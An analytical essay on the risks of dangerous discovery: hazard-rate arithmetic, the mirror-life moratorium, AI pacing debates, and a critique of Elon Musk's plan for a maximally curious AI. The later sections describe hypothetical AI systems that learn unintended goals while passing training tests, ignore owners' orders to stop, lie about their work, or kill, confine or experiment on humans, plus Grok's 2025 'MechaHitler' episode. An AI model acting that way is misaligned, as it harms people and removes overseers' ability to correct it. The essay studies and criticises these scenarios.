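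Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, proposed in 2019, is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people act from many different motives. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* gives his threshold for devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Civilisation might recover from such an event.

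The hypothesis points towards mass surveillance and some form of world government, which many people find as frightening as the technology. A government that could monitor every laboratory could also monitor its opponents' meetings, and if it became tyrannical, its subjects might never be able to remove it. People might also give up a lot of harmless tinkering if officials were watching. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, replies that Bostrom's critics often overstate his position. Bostrom says that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could cause a pandemic that killed billions. More generally, he thinks the case for surveillance and global governance is strong roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he discusses the drawbacks of both.

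Steering research itself, for example by refusing to fund certain projects, is less intrusive than watching the general public for misuse of the results. But it requires people to judge whether a discovery will be dangerous before anyone makes it, and in Szilard's case nobody could have.

Knowledge can also be dangerous by itself. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He thinks people easily overlook such risks, partly because they are often subtler than physical threats. *Types of information hazards* lists several kinds from his paper. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because the details themselves are dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous even without details. Drawing attention to information can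 also increase the risk, even when the information is already public, so warning people about a danger is difficult because the warning also shows malicious people where to look.

Ignorance is dangerous too. People who had never studied microbes would have no vaccines when a plague arrived, though they would also have no pathogens in their laboratories. The strength of this argument depends on where the threats come from. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets natural risks aside, citing an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one-in-870,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity. A civilisation that had never developed much science might therefore last a very long time, though many of its members would die young of infections. The stronger argument is that people already know how to build nuclear weapons. If they stopped all research now, they would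 still face that danger and would lose the chance to develop better defences against it.

### How much danger a gain is worth

A simple formula compares a pursuit's danger with its benefits. Suppose civilisation has a constant hazard rate *h*, the probability per year of a catastrophe from which it does not recover. Its expected survival time is then 1 ÷ *h* years. If each year has value *v*, the expected value of the future is *v* ÷ *h*.

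Now suppose that a pursuit raises the value of each year by a fraction *g* but adds *d* to the hazard rate. The expected value becomes *v*(1 + *g*) ÷ (*h* + *d*). This is larger than *v* ÷ *h* only if *h*(1 + *g*) is larger than *h* + *d*, which means that

*g* > *d* ÷ *h*.

The table shows what this implies for a pursuit that adds 0.01% a year to the hazard rate.

| Hazard rate before | Expected survival before | Expected survival after | Gain needed in the value of each year |
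|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 99 years | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 909 years | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 5,000 years | 100% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 9,091 years | 1,000% |

The added danger is the same in every row, but it takes more years from a safer civilisation. It shortens an expected future of 100 years by one year and an expected future of 10,000 years by half.

The value of a year can include interestingness as well as well-being. On the made-up scores used earlier for weighted sums, Pala scores 78.5 when interestingness has a weight of 0.3. Raising its interestingness from 75 to the maximum of 100 would add 7.5 points, or just under 10%. Even if only interestingness counted, the gain would be at most a third. If Pala's hazard rate is 0.01%, it should therefore never accept the pursuit in the table, however fascinating. The Pod is duller, so it has more to gain,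 but maximum interestingness would raise its score by about 44% at the same weight, which is still not enough.

The safer a civilisation is, the longer its expected future, and the harder it is to justify risking ruin for brief excitement. Suppose a project would double the value of life for ten years but carry a one-off 1% chance of ruin. If civilisation is expected to last a century, the expected loss is one year's worth of value, well below the ten years' worth gained. If it is expected to last 10,000 years, the expected loss is a hundred years' worth. A permanent gain, such as a lasting discovery, is different because it grows with the length of the future. If an experiment would make every later year 10% better, it justifies a one-off risk of ruin of up to about 9%, however long civilisation is expected to last.

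The calculation also changes when a discovery makes civilisation safer. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, and an experiment has a 1% chance of ending civilisation and a 99% chance of producing a defence that halves that rate. The experiment would raise civilisation's expected lifespan from 1,000 years to 1,980 (99% of 2,000), so it would be worth doing even if it were not interesting.

By the same arithmetic, halving the hazard rate would justify a one-off risk of almost 50%, which many people would call reckless. The formula values a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of 2,000 more years the same as 1,000 years for certain, and a cautious person need not agree. It also gives distant years the same weight as the present one. If the future is discounted at a rate *r*, *d* ÷ *h* becomes *d* ÷ (*h* + *r*). At 1% a year, the gain needed in the third row of the table falls from 100%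 to about 1%. So the claim that a safe civilisation has more to lose depends on caring about what happens thousands of years from now.

### Growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for AI-driven economic growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1%. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

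Society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the ratio of the growth rate to the risk, which is 10 here. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. That multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and extra goods matter less to them. How long society should continue depends on how quickly the multiple reaches 10.

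If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (economists call this logarithmic utility), they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance. If the danger were 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start, because the ratio would be 5, which is already below 6.

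Jones then considers a single gamble in which people either die immediately or get the benefits of AI. The table shows the largest risk of extinction he finds worth taking. Higher risk aversion means that extra consumption loses value faster, and a value of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility.

| Benefit if people survive | Risk aversion just above 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
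| Consumption grows by 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and lives last 200 years instead of 100 | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

In the last two columns, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth because well-being from consumption has a ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk because the gain and the loss are both measured in years of life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports very little tolerance of extinction risk when risk aversion is above 1 and much more when it is 1 or less.

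Giving the distant future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether lives get longer. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, since more is at stake, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if lives also double in length. Jones explains part of this with a simpler case. If the same number of people are born each year and all live twice as long, the population doubles, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that. Anyone who rejects the total view can also reject this reasoning.

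The same mathematics could apply to discovery. If the importance of later discoveries falls so fast that their total importance has a ceiling, even an endless supply of them would justify only a small risk of extinction. Curious people could defend a much larger risk if importance falls slowly enough that the total has no ceiling. Until we know which is true, nobody can confidently use future discoveries to defend a one-in-three chance of extinction.

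Jones leaves out spending on safety and notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

His model also assumes that stopping technological development is safe, an assumption Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop. If existing technology creates a 0.1% annual risk of ending civilisation and development stops, civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. It can survive indefinitely only if the annual risk falls towards zero fast enough. If later technology will reduce the risk in this way, faster development along the same path means less time spent at each dangerous stage.

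"Existential Risk and Growth" argues that the hazard rate, the yearly risk that civilisation destroys itself, could fall because richer people give up more for safety. In its model, technology raises the hazard, but a planner can lower it by sacrificing some consumption. At first people are poor and the planner sacrifices nothing, so the hazard rises. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future is worth more, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard falls. The paper calls this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution. In one simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead on this path would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Several of the inputs are illustrative,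 so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

The analysis changes if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. In a discussion of *Existential risk and economic growth*, someone asked Aschenbrenner about Bostrom's urn, since drawing the balls faster seems to bring the same total risk sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that speed doesn't change the total risk if each experiment carries a fixed risk. Speed increases it if experiments are more dangerous when people run several at once, and never running them is safest. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

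These results depend on someone choosing sensible safety policy for the whole world. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter relays Carl Shulman's criticism that an earlier version of the model treated safety policy as one global decision. Real countries and companies compete, and each may leave the others to pay for safety. According to *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the earlier version treated consumption as the source of risk, when technology is the more plausible cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current version resolves his objection, but they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

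A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points out that stopping technological progress might be better if the hazard is low now and the coming peak is very high. Suppose people could freeze technology at a hazard of 0.001% a year and expect 100,000 more years, or cross a peak that gives them a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely. Someone who cares about the whole of a potentially endless future would cross the peak, but someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years would freeze technology, because that gives a 99% chance of surviving that long.

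Jones's caution is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's preference for speed. A government could speed up research in general, because existing dangers make delay risky, and still refuse a particular gamble with a 10% chance of extinction.

### The decision about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. Chemists have made useful mirror molecules for decades, and some biologists hoped to build an entire mirror organism that could reproduce.

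In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called in the journal *Science* for nobody to create mirror organisms, and released a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had regarded making such organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. They feared that a mirror bacterium could escape the defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

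No mirror organism exists yet. The scientists estimated in 2024 that one was at least a decade away, and Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея* reports that no research group is known to be working towards one. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the subject. *The Economist* has called on countries to agree not to fund such organisms, to control orders for unusual biochemical components, and to restrict AI systems that could help make them.

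The main reason for doubt is that nobody has observed a mirror organism. According to KZ24, British government advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. A mirror bacterium would also find fewer nutrients it could use, according to The Straits Times. A sceptic could fairly say that the scientists want to forbid something because of a prediction that may be wrong.

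But the case against building mirror bacteria doesn't require the predicted catastrophe to be likely. If civilisation would otherwise last 10,000 years, a one-in-10,000 chance of ending it means an expected loss of one year of everything that everybody values. It is hard to see how satisfying curiosity about one kind of cell could be worth that much. We would also give up little, because the scientists who oppose mirror bacteria don't object to mirror molecules, which may lead to drugs that last longer in the body. These scientists would reconsider if somebody produced convincing evidence that mirror bacteria were safe.

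The 299-page report was a possible attention hazard, since it publicized which organism to worry about. But respected scientists already aimed to create that organism, so not publishing it might well have been riskier.

### The dispute over pacing AI

Deciding how fast to develop the most capable AI systems is harder, because they might reduce some dangers while creating others, and several companies are already competing to build them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own. The other two proposals face Shulman's problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer.

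Opponents of a slowdown can appeal to Trammell and Aschenbrenner. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, goes well beyond their findings when it draws the lesson that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies. It concerns speeding up all technology together, whereas the dispute is about one technology. If the main danger is that somebody builds an AI system nobody can control, the risk comes from making the discovery, and they consider the effect of speed on that kind of risk ambiguous.

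A better argument for speed is that AI could help people survive other inventions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers this the strongest reason to hurry. Synthetic biology might one day let anyone cause a catastrophe, and a superintelligent AI with the right goals would probably improve humanity's chances of surviving that period. But AI can also make such inventions arrive sooner. The Straits Times names progress in AI among the things bringing mirror life closer.

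People who favour a slower pace can reply that the order of inventions matters more than the overall speed. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, a company could delay a more powerful AI system while its researchers work on controlling the existing ones. Whether that would be wise depends on how much safety the extra time produces, which the two sides dispute far more than the arithmetic.

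### Keeping the interest and removing the danger

Simulation is the easiest way to make a dangerous pursuit safe. A pilot can crash a simulated aircraft a hundred times without being hurt. But a simulation can only show the consequences of what its makers put into it. Biologists who simulated a mirror bacterium might discover effects they had not thought of, but not the biological facts their program left out, which are what they most need to know. A more accurate simulation would leave out fewer of these facts, but one detailed enough to predict how a whole society would react to a plague might contain people who suffer from it.

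Isolation lets researchers study the dangerous thing itself in a sealed laboratory, or eventually on another planet. According to HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»*, John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, warns that absolute biological isolation doesn't exist. Small risks also add up over time. A laboratory with a 0.1% chance of an accident each year has nearly a 5% chance of at least one in fifty years. Isolation also slows discovery, because fewer people can take part and outsiders find it harder to check the results. It doesn't reduce information hazards unless the researchers also keep their findings secret, in which case the rest of civilisation learns nothing.

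Delaying a dangerous experiment is easier to justify if defences are on the way. Suppose the experiment that would halve an annual hazard rate of 0.1% has a 1% chance of ending everything, and ten years of safety research would cut that chance to 0.1%. Each year of waiting adds 0.05% of risk that the experiment would have removed. Waiting ten years therefore adds about 0.5% of risk and removes 0.9%, so it is the safer choice. If the research took more than about 18 years, waiting would be more dangerous than running the experiment now. Such calculations easily go wrong. For example, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model, but according to a correction from August 2025, its original code contained an error. With the new code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

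Delaying a dangerous pursuit until a defence exists need not give up any discoveries, since people can make them later, but curious people who die in the meantime will miss them. The delay could also become permanent, because researchers may be unable to develop a defence without studying the danger.

A cap on the probability of ruin would forbid any experiment above a certain risk, so that even an enormous benefit could not justify a 50% chance of extinction. But a cap on each experiment is not enough. If the limit is one in 10,000 and people run 10,000 experiments at that limit, they have a 63% chance of destroying themselves. A civilisation that hopes to last would also need to limit the combined risk of all its experiments. It could set a total of 1%, allow up to half of that in the first century, half of the remainder in the second, and so on, without ever exceeding the total.

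Such a budget would make later generations more cautious than earlier ones, which seems unfair, although they would also have more to lose. It could also rule out an experiment that would have made everyone safer, so a sensible version would count the danger an experiment removes as well as the danger it adds. The most serious weakness is that somebody has to estimate the probabilities. Researchers who want to run an experiment have a reason to guess low, and nobody can safely repeat the experiment enough times to check an estimate of one in 10,000.

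### Whether safe danger satisfies

People want different things from danger. Those who want a thrill can often get it safely, since roller coasters frighten even passengers who know they will be fine. Those who want to test their skill can climb with a rope, which doesn't make the rock any easier to hold. But some climbers want their mistakes to have real consequences, and they would probably find a simulated mountain as unappealing as most people find Nozick's experience machine. A society can usually let them take the real risk, because they are risking their own lives.

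An experimenter who is excited by her work because everyone's survival depends on it has a weaker claim to pursue it. The extra excitement comes from the risk to other people's lives, and her courage would be just as real if the work endangered only her. If she would find that version boring, other people have no obligation to risk their lives to make it more exciting.

Most scientists who do dangerous work presumably care about the answer and would be glad to get it safely. If they stop, their question may stay unanswered. The biologists who gave up on mirror organisms accepted that loss voluntarily. They may never see a mirror cell divide, but they can still make and study mirror molecules.

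## Giving an AI curiosity as its main value

Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by making it very curious, and he expects concern for humanity to follow from that curiosity. The biologists who abandoned their work on mirror organisms were curious, but they also cared about the people their work might kill.

### Musk's proposal

When Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said it would try to build a maximally curious and maximally truth-seeking AI. Such an AI would try to understand the universe, and he thought it would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), which quotes these remarks, Musk preferred curiosity to a moral code because he disliked having to decide whose morality an AI should learn and feared that an AI trained to be good might flip into its opposite.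 Alexander replies that he has seen little evidence of such flips, and that if they did happen, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer moon rocks to cities.

Musk defended the proposal at length in February 2026, when the podcasters Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison interviewed him. He predicted that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined in perhaps five or six years, and that people would eventually have less than 1% of all intelligence. He thinks it would be foolish to assume they could stay in control, so he wants AI to have values that would lead it to keep them. His argument goes roughly like this:

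1. A mind can't understand the universe unless it is curious and exists.
2. An AI with this aim will therefore want intelligence to last and spread, in many kinds as well as large amounts.
3. Because it is curious about everything, it will want to see what becomes of humanity.
4. Eliminating people would gain it only a few more robots or solar cells, and would lose all the information associated with humanity.
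5. So it will keep humanity, and will want humanity to grow.

The arithmetic behind the fourth step is sound for an AI that has spread through the solar system. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. But an AI still confined to Earth would compete with people for land and electricity. People might also switch it off or build a rival, so getting rid of them could gain it much more than a few robots.

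Musk made a similar argument to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in October 2026. In a Chinese translation of the interview on the business site Huxiu, he says that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution, and that people living on several planets would be far richer in information than a dead universe.

### What curiosity does for its subjects

Alexander objects that scientists' interest in fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. Laboratories do keep fly populations alive for generations, so curiosity can protect a species, which is much of what Musk wants from it. But it does far less for an individual fly, which a researcher may breed with a defect, kill and examine under a microscope.

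Patel made a similar point, saying that people are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had instead created protected zones for them. Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best people could hope for. Musk said he thought Grok, xAI's AI model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would certainly emphasise this to it. By October, Musk was predicting a similar outcome himself, telling Isaacson that a superintelligence would probably treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance and not interfering.

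Nature reserves are weak evidence that a curious AI would protect people, because many of the people who support reserves feel sorry for the animals or think it wrong to kill them. Scientific interest in chimpanzees led researchers to infect some of them with hepatitis. Chimpanzees are endangered despite the reserves, largely because people want their forests and their meat. To keep people safe in a reserve, an AI would need some of the sympathy that led humans to set up reserves, and curiosity doesn't provide that.

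### When suffering is informative

A curious AI might find misery at least as interesting as happiness. Alexander imagines one that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. A few thousand people would be enough to study most kinds of suffering, but a maximally curious AI would want to know about every kind, and there are so many that it might use far more people.

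Human researchers have run a study of this kind. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed about 400 black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the untreated disease did to them. The researchers let the men believe they were getting treatment and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. They wanted a true answer to a real medical question, so more curiosity would not have stopped them, though rules about consent might have.

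Patel raised the same difficulty about truth-seeking. Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered real physics, he said, so being truthful about physics doesn't make anyone good. Musk replied that scientists stuck in such a system need not believe in it. His example was the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said was nearly executed for wanting to go to the Moon instead of making weapons. Patel pointed out that von Braun then helped the Nazis anyway. This seems to settle the point in Patel's favour, because a rocket has to obey the same laws of physics whether its target is the Moon or London.

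Musk also thinks humanity may already be surviving because it is interesting. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* quotes his remark to Isaacson that if people live in a simulation, whoever runs it will end the boring simulations, so "the most important thing is just don't be boring". But a spectator who wants entertainment has as much reason to prolong a war as to end it. A galactic Westeros would hold that spectator's interest while its slaves suffered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, argues that people should act as if they were not in a simulation, because most of the value of their decisions lies in the case where they are not.

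### When the interest runs out

According to Alexander, scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI could similarly satisfy its curiosity about human flourishing and move on to something else.

Suppose an AI gains 1,000 units of information in its first year of studying people, and each later year yields 90% as much as the one before. If it could gain a steady 20 units a year by using Earth for something else, it would gain more information by switching after 38 years. If the other use yielded only 1 unit a year, it would switch after 66 years. So even if the AI found people fascinating for the first decade, that wouldn't protect them for long.

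Musk can reply that people keep changing, unlike a colony of rats. The question of what becomes of humanity has no final answer while humanity lasts, so the amount the AI learns from people each year might never fall that far. This reply works as long as people continue to surprise the AI, but what surprises people may not surprise a much more intelligent observer. An adult who knows the best strategy for noughts and crosses learns nothing from watching two children play, even if the children find every game new.

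Musk himself has suggested that greater minds might find people dull. In a December 2026 interview with *Tablet* magazine, reported by the Chinese news site ifeng.com, he guessed that aliens may not have contacted humanity because they consider it too primitive. He compared them to travellers who sail past an island of chimpanzees, take a look and leave because there is nothing to talk about. The chimpanzees survive because the travellers leave, but an AI built on Earth would already be here and might have other uses for the planet.

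### Simulations and invented creatures

Even an AI that never lost interest in people might not need living ones. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles, and then run simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

As with mirror bacteria, simulations would leave out whatever the AI didn't yet know, so an AI that wanted the truth about people would have a reason to keep some real people and check its models against them. This would protect people best at the beginning, when the models were poor. As the models improved, the AI would learn less from each check, and it might never need more than a small sample of people.

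Mowshowitz argues that Musk conflates understanding the universe, which is xAI's mission, with observing as many interesting things as possible. An AI that only wanted to understand the universe could make its task easier by making the universe simpler. For example, it could settle the question of where humanity is going by ensuring that humanity has no future. An AI that wanted to observe interesting things would have a reason to keep people, but it might also rearrange their lives to make them more interesting to watch, which Mowshowitz doubts they would enjoy.

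Patel asked Musk whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms. "But we're more interesting than rocks," Musk said. Patel replied that people were less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that more copies of the same robot would add very little, so eliminating humanity for them would make no sense. But Patel and Mowshowitz both point out that the AI could make the robots different from each other. Alexander asks whether the AI might prefer intelligent lizard-people, particularly after studying humans for a thousand years.

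Musk could defend his view better by dropping the claim that people are more interesting than anything else the AI could make. Suppose the AI has already filled a billion star systems with invented creatures. Filling one more might teach it very little, whereas people would still be its only living evidence of where it came from. The AI also couldn't undo their extinction, so if it was unsure what it would want to know later, it would have a reason to keep them, and it would give up little by leaving one planet alone.

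This is a fairly good argument that a curious AI would keep some people somewhere, but it doesn't show that the AI would keep eight billion of them or let them live as they liked. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would kill people, because happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. The case for keeping a sample weakens their prediction of extinction but not their point about efficiency, since a few thousand people in an enclosure would preserve much of the information with a tiny fraction of the resources.

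### Whose curiosity it would be

Human curiosity is selective. A child may learn the names of forty dinosaurs but find a spelling list boring. Many adults know more about a prince's marriage than about carbon, although learning about carbon would help them understand far more of the world. These preferences come from human nature, upbringing and personal taste, and an AI would not share them unless its makers managed to pass them on.

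An AI with different preferences could be intensely curious about the wrong things. Alexander imagines it finding that the most complex and unpredictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form. It might then grow a trillion fingers in vats, while feeding everyone nutrient sludge because it considered their food culture too simple to preserve. A mathematical definition of curiosity wouldn't necessarily help, because some definitions score random noise higher than people, as in the noisy TV problem.

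Somebody therefore has to decide which truths an AI should care about and how much. That is close to the question of whose morality to teach it, which Musk hoped to avoid. Curiosity is only one human value, so specifying it might be easier than specifying all of morality. But an AI given only curiosity, even if it were specified exactly right, would lack the other values that stop curious people from hurting each other.

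### Whether training could produce it

Developers train values into a modern AI by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, rather than writing the values in directly, so the AI may learn something different from what they intended. Alexander gives the example of an AI that discovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It passes every test of curiosity, but it has learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, because there would be nothing left to know. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would make the world more complicated. During training, both might behave just like the AI that Musk wants.

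Yudkowsky and Soares think xAI has already run into this problem. In 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Musk admitted that Grok had been too easy to manipulate. Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up what he had said about controversial subjects.

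The episode shows that instructing a chatbot to speak plainly can have very different effects from those intended. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because xAI had given a chatbot new instructions rather than training it from the start to value discovery. Musk planned to train new versions on cleaner data. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that to fail as well, because good behaviour in training may not last once an AI has more options. They compare this to the human appetite, which led people to eat healthy food on the savannah but now leads them to eat Oreos.

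Alexander accepts that every AI company has this problem, but he thinks curiosity makes it harder to solve. Companies can already sell an AI that follows orders, so they get years of practice at noticing when it doesn't. It is less clear how a maximally curious AI would be useful in an office. Small errors could also be unusually bad, since an AI with a slightly wrong idea of curiosity might want to vivisect people. And if an obedient AI does something terrible after its owner tells it to be curious, the owner can tell it to stop, while an AI with curiosity as its main value has no reason to listen. This is an advantage of obedience, provided the AI does obey and its owner wants it to stop.

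### Musk's replies

When Patel asked why an AI that was good at science would care about human consciousness, Musk said, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." He thought trying was better than not trying. He had been similarly tentative before. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that he believed AI would "most likely" be good for people and wanted to be there to see it even if it was not. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that when he and Isaacson discussed a world where humans were no longer in charge, he joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

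It is reasonable to claim only a probability, but whether trying is better than not trying depends on what would happen otherwise. A superintelligent AI that didn't care about people at all might kill them for their resources, and making it curious would give them some chance of survival. However, surviving as experimental subjects could be worse than dying. Suppose, for illustration, that a curious AI had a 30% chance of letting people flourish, a 40% chance of keeping them in misery and a 30% chance of killing them. If the misery would be as bad as the flourishing would be good, an AI that was certain to kill everyone would be less bad. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a better chance of survival isn't enough to make the curious AI the better choice.

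People could also decide not to build such an AI. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger's reply to Musk that governments could agree to ban superintelligent AI internationally. Musk said in 2023 that he would pause AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. His argument for trying to build a curious AI is therefore strongest if somebody will build a superintelligence whatever he does, and weaker if the promise of a safe, curious AI makes people more willing to build one.

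Musk proposes other safeguards besides curiosity. He told Patel that he wants tools for looking inside an AI's mind and tracing a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin. He also expects to train AI by testing its designs against reality, because nobody can fool physics. Patel objected that an AI could design an engine that worked and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk proposed to Isaacson that competing companies test each other's models a week before release. These measures might well help, but they would help just as much if the AI had a different main value.

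In the *Tablet* interview he moved further from his original argument. According to Huxiu's translation, he praised an idea he had heard years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, that AI should maximise the total freedom of action of all people, as long as they don't harm others. He also said that people should remain as a safety backstop, because they have shown they can survive on Earth, while nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. Neither idea depends on people being interesting. Maximising freedom is a much better answer to the fruit-fly objection, since an experimental subject in a tank has hardly any freedom. But an AI that maximised total freedom might still lock up a few people if that gave everyone else more freedom.

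### An AI that never gets bored

An AI with no curiosity might be dangerous in the opposite way. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. As one example, he imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach.

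Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something. It would produce the feeling of making an important discovery without discovering anything, much like Nozick's experience machine. Yudkowsky claims that leaving out any one of several values would ruin the future, not that leaving out any value at all would. A hedonist could object that an endless excellent experience is no disaster if somebody is having it. Most other people would probably agree with Yudkowsky that something had gone badly wrong.

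Musk seems to expect an intelligent AI to get bored. He told Patel that there is probably a limit to how much intelligence anyone should put into a self-driving car, because too much would be like shutting Einstein in the car with nothing else to do. Mowshowitz replies that the car will not get bored. Nobody has shown that intelligence alone would make an AI dislike repetition.

A better reason to expect an AI to seek novelty is that any capable agent has to explore. But like the AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, it may stop exploring once further searching is no longer worthwhile.

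Suppose an AI does one activity a day and wants the highest total value. An activity it has never tried is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, so it is worth 50 on average. Trying a new activity usually means a worse day than repeating the best one it knows, but if the new one is better, the AI can repeat it every remaining day.

| Best activity so far | Average loss from a day spent trying a new one | Average gain on each later day | Later days needed to make up the loss |
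|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| 98 | 48 | 0.02 | 2,400 |
| 99.9 | 49.9 | 0.00005 | 998,000 |

With a million days ahead of it, the AI should stop exploring once it finds an activity worth about 99.9. This takes about a thousand tries on average, and the AI then repeats that activity for the remaining 999,000 days. With a longer future, it would explore for more days but a smaller share of the total. With a trillion days, it would explore for about a million of them, or one day in a million.

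An AI that explores only to find the best activity could still produce a very monotonous galaxy, even if it never stopped exploring. If the world keeps changing, the AI has to check whether its favourite activity is still the best, and if there is no limit to how good activities can be, searching may always be worthwhile. But a small part of the AI could do the searching while the rest repeated the best activity found so far. To keep exploring after it stops being useful, an AI has to value discovery or variety for its own sake, as people apparently do.

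### Curiosity as one value among several

An AI that cares about well-being could benefit from some curiosity. If it could make people equally happy in a monotonous world or a varied one, curiosity would give it a reason to choose the varied one. Curiosity would also give it a reason to preserve irreplaceable things, such as a dying language or a species of beetle, even if nobody had found a use for them.

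Curiosity might also help an AI improve its other values. Alexander worries that an AI trained on its makers' values could prevent further moral progress. He points out that people with mostly good principles eventually noticed that slavery contradicted those principles. An AI that wanted to know whether its principles were right might notice similar contradictions. But it would also need to care about acting well, since an AI could be fascinated by moral philosophy without ever acting on it.

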